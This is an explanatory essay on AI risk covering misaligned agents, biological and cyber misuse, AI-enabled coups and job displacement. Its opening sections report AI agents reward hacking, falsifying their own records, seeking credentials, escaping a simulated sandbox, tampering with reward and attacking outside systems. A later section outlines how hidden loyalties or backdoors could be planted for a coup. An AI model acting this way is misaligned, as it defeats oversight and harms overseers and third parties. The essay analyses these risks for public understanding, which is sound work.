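Anthropic has also studied where such behaviour comes from. It trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulations that drew on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

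This experiment is better evidence about causes than the incidents are, because Anthropic could compare the model before and after training. It suggests that a badly set task can lead to an unintended goal, as when developers accidentally reward cheating and the model later cheats in situations they didn't foresee. The experiment doesn't prove that this process caused the summer's incidents. Another language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic chose environments it already knew to be flawed.

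Ordinary training has flaws of this kind too. In April, before the disclosures, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as rewarding cheating or containing broken tasks.

Both companies halted some work after the incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

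The developers' assessments of the remaining risk differ in tone. Anthropic considers its production models unlikely to seek reward in the more dangerous ways, though it accepts that they "are not perfectly aligned". OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that its models are becoming capable enough that a real loss of control could occur. Anthropic bases its view largely on its own tests and simulations, and both companies still have to run models with fewer safeguards to find out what they can do.

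### How close was this to a loss of control?

The agents at OpenAI sought some things the theory of instrumental goals predicts, such as credentials, computing resources and wider access. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for anything that might help the group. But in the transcripts, these efforts are mostly connected to beating the grader. Agents researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts include small, successful tests of this, but the agents seldom wrote about hiding from humans. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some simply waited for it to return.

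None of these incidents involved a lasting loss of control, and investigators found no system that pursued power for its own sake over a long period. The evidence is most limited for 13 to 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure, because OpenAI had set 13 July as the end of the independent investigation. The agents also ran only for days, so their transcripts provide little evidence of what such a model would do with more time.

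## How could people use AI to cause mass harm?

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but someone could ask them to carry out such an attack, which would take the same skills. Some people might use AI to seize a state, which takes a lot of organisation, but someone who only wants to kill people or cause disruption needs much less.

AI could make this kind of misuse worse by enabling more people to do serious damage, or by helping people who already can to do more. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools they could use. A chatbot that repeats a library textbook gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

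### Counting the people who could do it

Here is an invented example. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to carry out a certain kind of attack, and each year one capable person in a million attempts it. The expected number of attempts is

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 a year,

or about one a century. If AI raises the number of capable people to 1,000,000, the expected number rises to 1 a year. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year goes from about 1 per cent to about 63 per cent, although nobody has become more malicious.

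The example assumes that newly capable people are as likely to attack as the experts were. They may be more likely to, since experts have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. But most people who gain an ability from a chatbot will never think of using it to attack, so they may instead be less likely to.

It also counts attempts, most of which might fail. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that an attacker with good information would still have to obtain materials, make and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

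Modest AI help with every stage of an attack can raise its chance of success more than excellent help with one stage. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. An AI system that makes one stage certain to succeed doubles this to about 6 per cent. A system that raises every stage to 70 per cent brings the total to about 17 per cent, more than five times the original figure.

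Defenders can use the same arithmetic, since reducing the chance of success at any one stage from 50 per cent to 5 cuts an attacker's overall chance tenfold. Guerra's team recommends obstacles at every stage: controlling access to dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond to an attack and trace its source. Guerra thinks safeguards on AI models might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme.

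### Novices in the laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to put people in a laboratory and count how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

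Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered people and weak evidence that they didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

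A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which was not planned in advance, suggested that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models tended to get further before failing, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

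None of this evidence supports anything close to the hundredfold increase in the invented example, at least for models from mid-2025. Participants in the trial also had an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

The models have improved since then, but how much that would help depends on why participants failed. Better models could help a lot if the advice was wrong, but might help little if participants failed because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice.

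Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' chats and notebooks to re-examine one task's planning step, which people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than about 21 per cent (12 of 56).

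The 29 may have been the most careful participants, so the others might not have done as well even with a correct plan. Still, bad advice clearly explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is reasonable but untested.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet-only group managed a cell-culture task that Hong and colleagues had expected to depend on hands-on teaching. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

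### What the developers have concluded

Developers can't wait for a new trial each time they release a model, so they set capability thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

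The second decision is becoming harder. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again found that its next version, Mythos 5.1, did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations.

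OpenAI has rated its leading models "High" in biology since July 2025 as a precaution. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the first model it rated High could do this.

These ratings are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues tested whether they could detect uplift from older models, while a precautionary rating means a developer can't rule out uplift from a new one. Only the trial measured what people actually did, but it didn't cover current models, as the ratings do.

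CB-2 also concerns a different kind of attacker from the one in the invented example. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies expertise that researchers already have, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Experts quoted there consider organisations with laboratories and trained staff the more immediate risk. AI could make each attack by such an organisation more damaging, even if the number of capable people stayed the same.

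Real cases are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, but legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. In India, police investigated suspected plotters who had used chatbots to look for information about a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

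### Attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks involve fewer physical obstacles. An AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself, so researchers can test much more of an attack without a human participant.

AISI built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

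The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it was probably better.

The test networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, and the agent started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

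OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet this standard. During expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

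OpenAI was rating its own product, so the rating needs outside confirmation. The company has a commercial reason to make Astra sound impressive, but it also had to add safeguards and delay parts of the release because of the rating.

Safeguards on the model itself are unlikely to be enough. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving prohibited hacking help, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also adds filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

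People had already used AI in real attacks by 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

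That percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures labour saved, not uplift. A state-sponsored group could probably have attacked some of these targets without Claude, but Claude let it attack more of them with fewer people. Espionage is also much less serious than mass harm, although an attacker who can get into a chemical manufacturer to steal documents might be able to do worse things there.

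### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models. If a software maker finds and fixes a flaw before release, no attacker can exploit it, so AI could eventually make software much safer. The more urgent disagreement is about the next few years.

Attackers could gain an advantage even if AI speeds up both attack and defense. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a software flaw after it becomes public, and a hospital needs 20 days to install the fix, so the hospital is safe. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the hospital's to 10. The hospital installs the fix twice as fast, but it is exposed for nine days.

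Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google found something similar in November 2026. Attackers were still mostly targeting known flaws that organisations had not yet fixed, but much faster and on a much larger scale. Attackers can also learn from the fixes where the flaws were.

Several security specialists think AI has given attackers an advantage over defenders. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports that the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, holds this view. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who has no commercial interest in the claim, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that software makers had been issuing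 fixes at record rates, and that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

One figure seems to support the opposite view. Attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month a year earlier, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*. But this compares a single month with an average, counts flaws rather than attacks, and doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI.

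Defenders have some advantages too. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes research by the security firm Horizon3, in which 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers. Another firm, Ensign InfoSecurity, found that all ten models it tested could break into a system, but at least half struggled to move through it reliably afterwards. Both firms sell security services, and developers could train future models to recognise decoys. Still, the results suggest that AISI's tests on undefended networks overstate what the same models could do against a prepared organisation.

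For now, attackers probably have an advantage over organisations that are slow to install software fixes, and a smaller one, if any, over those that fix flaws quickly and monitor their networks. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because nobody can make a population immune overnight.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer of a closed model can refuse requests, suspend accounts and add new filters. It loses those powers over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Guerra's team found that several open-weight models were "quite comparable" to the leading ones and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Guerra also notes that such models support open research and let organisations avoid depending on an outside company.

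Restrictions on a closed model therefore protect the public mainly until an open-weight model can do the same things. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models lag by about four months, they could complete tasks a little over half as long as the leading models could (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55). Two later models beat the trend. Faster progress would widen the gap in ability, but with the same lag, defenders would still have only four months before the public could download a model as capable as today's leading ones.

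Defenders can fix many software flaws in four months if they get access to the leading models first, as OpenAI intends with Astra. Building new laboratories or stockpiling vaccines against an unfamiliar disease would take much longer. The head start may also be shorter than four months, since Google has found criminals reselling stolen access to closed models.

### Does it matter whether the AI seems human?

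An attacker gains almost nothing from a model's human manner. Claude's ability to find flaws in software would be just as useful to a hacker without its name, personality and conversational style. A model that had those traits but only ELIZA's ability would be useless to the hacker.

Some AI systems relevant to mass harm are not human-like, so making AI less human-like would not change them. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which are models of genetic sequences, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The work also has medical uses.

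Unlike the attacks described here, impersonation fraud and mass persuasion work by making a victim respond to a machine as if to a human. The human-like trait that comes closest to mattering in these attacks is skill with language. A novice who doesn't know the right terms needs a model that can understand a badly worded question, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor questions much better than mid-2025 models did. That skill would be just as useful to the novice if the model never said "I" or expressed sympathy.

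## How could AI put lasting power in the hands of a few?

A ruler needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to run the state and workers to pay for it, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. If leaders do too much harm to the population that soldiers and police come from, those forces can overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. AI that did their work would weaken both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more broadly that a dictator whose AI systems performed the state's key functions would no longer need people to perform them.

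Suppose, as an invented example, that a coup needs 100 people and each has a 3 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, the chance rises to 0.97⁵, or about 86 per cent.

Real conspirators influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. The decisions of copies of one AI model are probably even less independent, because the copies share the same training. If one copy will carry out an illegal order, most of the others probably will too. Copies can differ, as when some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But a ruler could test a model in advance and retrain it until refusals became rare, which no general can do with an army.

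This danger comes from AI that does exactly what the people in charge want, whereas the misalignment argument is about AI that works against them. Progress on making AI obedient could therefore make a coup easier. Developers could instead train a system to obey within limits, much as American officers swear an oath to the Constitution and not to a commander. But someone has to decide the limits, and a leader who controls the system may be able to remove them.

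### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out three routes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

In the first, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. This could look ordinary at the start, because armed forces already answer to a head of state or government, and a military that buys obedient machines can say it is only preserving the chain of command.

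The second route is through hidden loyalties, where someone involved in building a system trains it to serve them secretly while behaving normally for everyone else. Like a deceptively aligned system, it might pass ordinary tests by hiding its goal, but here a person has chosen the goal and can teach the system when to hide it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also mentions backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions inserted by insiders as ways to take over military AI.

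The third is exclusive access, where a few people control a system much stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. They don't need to corrupt the government's AI if they can outmatch it.

### One coup from start to finish

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about companies' internal use of AI systems, describes how a coup might begin. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and, with no one overseeing them, start using it for their own ends. The rest of this version is invented.

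1. The executive asks for a copy that never refuses and keeps no record of her requests. Engineers have to make it, and any of them can decline or report her. This is easier if company rules require a second team's approval and no executive can switch off the logs.
2. She uses the copy to plant a hidden loyalty in the company's next product, by adding training examples in which the model obeys anyone who gives a certain code. Outside auditors could find the examples. Their chances are worse if they have to search with the company's own AI, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI.
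3. The government buys the product to run drones, military communications and much of its office work. It could stop her without knowing about her, by buying from several developers and keeping some armed units under direct human control.
4. During a disputed election she gives the code. Drones surround public buildings, and commanders stop receiving one another's messages. Soldiers can still resist if they have weapons and radios that work without the model.
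5. She now has to govern. Officials and workers can refuse to cooperate, and foreign governments can refuse to recognise her. Refusal by officials and workers has little force if AI already does their jobs.

Any one of these defences might be enough to stop such a plan, so there is good reason to doubt it would work. But the defences could also fail together. A government that lets one model run its weapons, communications and offices has weakened most of its later defences before the coup begins. The early defences take less effort, but they rely on people to stop their own boss.

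There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, and the plan requires AI that can reliably run large parts of a state. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that an executive who tried it might also lose control of the system.

### Keeping power

Surveillance has always needed people to listen, read and decide whom to follow. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that automated processing of images and sound would let states carry out surveillance on an enormous scale, including to suppress debate. It tells the story of Avinash, who is angry about corruption and cyberattacks, writes long posts urging people to protest, and buys materials for a sign and some smoke bombs. Before he has protested, a system with "99.9% accuracy" flags him and the authorities come to take him away.

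When plotters are rare, even a system that accurate will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 500 people in a country of 50 million are planning violence, and the system is right about 99.9 per cent of the plotters and 99.9 per cent of everyone else. It flags nearly all the plotters, but also about 50,000 harmless people, who make up 99 per cent of everyone flagged. A police force trying to prevent violence should find this unacceptable, but a ruler who wants to frighten people out of protesting might not mind.

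*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it could put pressure on anyone. This is a forecast, and surveillance can also mislead the people who run it, because citizens who know they are being watched learn to hide what they think. Still, a ruler doesn't need to know everyone's opinions to stop people from organising.

A group could also keep its advantage by growing faster than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a group A that is further along the same growth curve as group B. If both grow at the same constant rate, A stays ahead by the same percentage. The lead widens if growth itself speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of A's economy at time t is C/(T − t), which rises more and more steeply as t approaches T, and that B follows τ years behind. The ratio of A's economy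 to B's is then

1 + τ/(T − t).

On such a curve, a modest lead could become overwhelming without any attack. With a lead of one year, A is 10 per cent larger than B ten years before T, twice as large one year before T, and eleven times as large about five weeks before T. No real economy could follow this curve all the way, and B could catch up by copying A's technology.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

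In 2026, the US government and Anthropic fought over whether an AI supplier may limit what a state does with its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

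In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

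Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough, and for mass domestic surveillance because it violates fundamental rights. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports the Pentagon's position that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose.

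The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different statute. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), says the appeals court found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people might die as a result. The majority did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part. The panel ruled two to one, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic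 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the court on 18 November not to do so.

If the ruling stands, it weakens the hope that a machine's refusal to obey could replace a soldier's. A government may treat the chance of refusal as a security risk, so developers that want defence contracts have a reason to train their models not to refuse. The government's worry is serious, since an army can't depend on a weapon that might stop in the middle of a battle. Anthropic's executives are also unelected, and a company with a veto over the military would itself hold a lot of power.

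The case is not evidence that anyone was planning a coup. Anthropic's limits were also a much weaker check than a soldier's refusal. They existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude, so a leader willing to break the law could have ignored them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed briefs in the case, sensibly concludes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should limit surveillance by law, so that people don't have to rely on the whims of companies.

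The dispute also gave the government a reason to look for hidden loyalties. Its original risk assessment relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to Claude after deployment. The government backed away from this claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic undisputedly had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court's finding clears Anthropic of the backdoor charge, but a buyer who can't see inside a model still can't easily rule out a loyalty that someone trained into it.

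### How concentrated is control now?

Only a few companies can afford to build the strongest general systems. Anthropic, for example, has announced a single funding round of $65 billion. These companies also use systems that nobody outside them can use. OpenAI was slow to notice what its unreleased research model was doing to Hugging Face, and outsiders would be even less likely to notice an executive misusing such a model.

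Competition makes it harder for one company to take exclusive control of advanced AI. No leading developer has kept a long lead, and open-weight models follow within months. This protection would weaken if progress sped up, because a few months' lead would then be a bigger advantage. Publishing a model also doesn't give people the computers they would need to run a million copies of it.

Competition among AI developers prevents one company from dictating to a government, but it also lets the government replace a company that says no. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because he had other suppliers.

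Slow institutions are probably the better protection for now. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. Ending that work is also slow. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives the Department of War's deadline for ending all work with the company as 30 September, seven months after the president's order. Such delays give legislators and courts time to object to a dangerous arrangement, but they would also make one hard to undo. And a coup would require only enough of the armed forces and a few central offices to adopt AI, not the whole economy.

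A few developers already control the strongest AI systems. Control of a state would give them much more power, but no developer is close to being able to seize one.

### Restrict access or spread it?

Letting fewer people use an AI's dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, keeps those capabilities from criminals. But it also leaves a handful of people with abilities that nobody else can match. Publishing the model would remove their advantage and give the same abilities to everyone who wants to cause harm.

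Whether it is more dangerous to share an AI capability widely or to restrict it to a few depends on the capability. One malicious user among millions may be enough to cause a disaster with a biological weapon, and giving everyone the same knowledge doesn't protect anyone because the other users can't cancel out the harm. A coup, however, has to overcome opposition. If a legislature, the courts and rival companies have AI about as good as the plotters', they may be able to detect the plan and resist it.

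This suggests restricting the capabilities that let one person kill many, and sharing the ones that help institutions watch and defend themselves. Hacking is the hardest case because it belongs in both groups. Several independent institutions could have access to a system like Astra without the public being able to download it. But they would have to be independent in practice, and a government that chooses all the testers could pick ones friendly to it.

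Some of the conflict disappears if outsiders can see how a company uses its strongest system without being able to use it. An auditor who can read the logs of an executive's requests doesn't need the ability to make the same requests. But access to logs won't help an institution defend itself once a coup has begun.

### Would it matter if the machines seemed less human?

This danger would be almost the same if the machines didn't act like humans. Drones can surround a parliament, and software can search millions of messages for signs of protest, without looking or talking like a person. A charming chatbot that couldn't command a unit or run a tax office would give a ruler little help in replacing the people who do those jobs.

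AI soldiers and officials would resemble people in the sense that they would take over human roles. Removing that resemblance would mean keeping even machine-like AI out of those jobs. AI is useful to a would-be dictator because it can do the work and will obey. A highly capable system that reliably refused illegal orders would be about as much of an obstacle as the KGB unit in Moscow was.

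## What happens when machines are built to take people's places?

People could lose their leverage over employers and rulers even if nobody plots to take it away. A company or ministry might buy software to do its clerks' work just to cut costs or shorten queues. If enough of them do this, the people in charge may no longer need most of the population, a situation similar to the one after a successful AI-enabled coup.

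### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) puts part of the blame on the goal that Turing's imitation game set for AI research. He separates automation, in which machines do what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines help people do things they couldn't do before. He uses "human-like AI" to mean AI that reproduces human abilities, whether or not it has a face or a friendly manner.

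Workers can bargain because an employer loses something if they leave. Imagine a clerk who produces £1,000 worth of work a week and earns £700. One tool costs £300 a week and does the clerk's whole job. Another costs the same and doubles what the clerk produces, but does nothing without a clerk. If the clerk's pay stays at 70 per cent of what is left after the cost of the tool, the money divides like this:

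| Per week | No tool | Replacing tool | Assisting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Cost of tool | £0 | £300 | £300 |
| Clerk's pay | £700 | £0 | £1,190 |
| Left for the owner | £300 | £700 | £510 |

The tool that assists the clerk produces more, but the owner earns more by replacing the clerk. Other clerks lose too, even if they keep their jobs, because no employer has to pay them more than £300 for work that a £300 tool can do.

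The result depends on the assumptions. If the clerk moves to an equally productive job, the economy gains the same amount from either tool. If the clerk's pay stayed at £700 because many people could use the assisting tool, the owner would keep £1,000 and prefer that tool. Customers also have to want twice as much work, or the firm will need only half as many clerks. Brynjolfsson's encouraging example is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers but increased demand for flights so much that the number of pilots grew.

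Brynjolfsson argues that income and political influence used to be spread out because most economically useful knowledge was in people's heads, where no employer could own it. A company can own and copy knowledge stored in a machine. A government could still tax the owners and share the money, but the recipients would have little to bargain with if someone later cut the payments. Brynjolfsson's "trap" is a situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

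He thinks the incentives to automate are too strong. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know those abilities are possible. Managers can replace people with machines one task at a time without redesigning the business. American tax law also favours machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

### One worker's loss and another's gain

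In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's task can augment many other people. If AI takes over a rare skill, more workers can compete for a job that used to require it. For example, satellite navigation let people who could drive but didn't know a city's streets work as taxi drivers, and drivers who had memorised the streets lost much of their advantage.

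Augmentation can also hurt people. A tool that helps only people with rare, well-paid skills may increase inequality, according to an article from the Rotman School of Management. Who gains from a tool therefore depends more on whose ability it copies than on whether it copies a human ability at all.

This is a good answer to Brynjolfsson's advice about what researchers should build, but a weaker one to his warning, because people can gain only if they still have something to contribute. Satellite navigation helped new taxi drivers because someone still had to drive, but a self-driving car removes that task too. AI that could match skilled people across most kinds of work would leave far fewer tasks for newly qualified workers to move into.

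### Young workers and the remote-work explanation

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early signs of replacement in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take on their tasks. They compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

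Job losses were not widespread in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

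Employment has declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it mostly to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. This fits the Turing Trap well, but the evidence on wages fits less well, because base pay has not adjusted as employment has. Workers who still have jobs don't yet seem to have lost much bargaining power.

Remote work may explain much of the gap. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people.

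When Lambert and Schindler tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a large increase in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

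A study by the economist Joshua Mask also found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but it found no consistent harm from exposure to AI (described in Temple University, 2026). Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they control for remote work. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed high interest rates, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education and is smaller in national surveys, and that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

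One of the two studies counts jobs, while the other mainly counts the junior share of hiring. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, so they can't rule out a larger effect of AI in 2026. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of remote work.

### When institutions no longer depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a much larger claim than the Turing Trap. People influence the economy, culture and the state through explicit choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, but also because those systems need people to run. Rulers need soldiers and taxpayers, and a culture that left its members unable to work would have trouble surviving. AI could remove the influence people have from being needed, even if elections continued as usual.

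When people lose influence over one system, it is harder for them to keep influence over the others. Suppose wage earners provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue, so a strike by half of them threatens 40 per cent of it. If machines take over most paid work and wage earners provide only 10 per cent, the same strike threatens 5 per cent. People with less income also have less to spend on newspapers, political parties and lawsuits. If AI produces most of what they read and watch, it may persuade them that the new arrangement is natural, so that fewer of them vote for laws that would restore their income.

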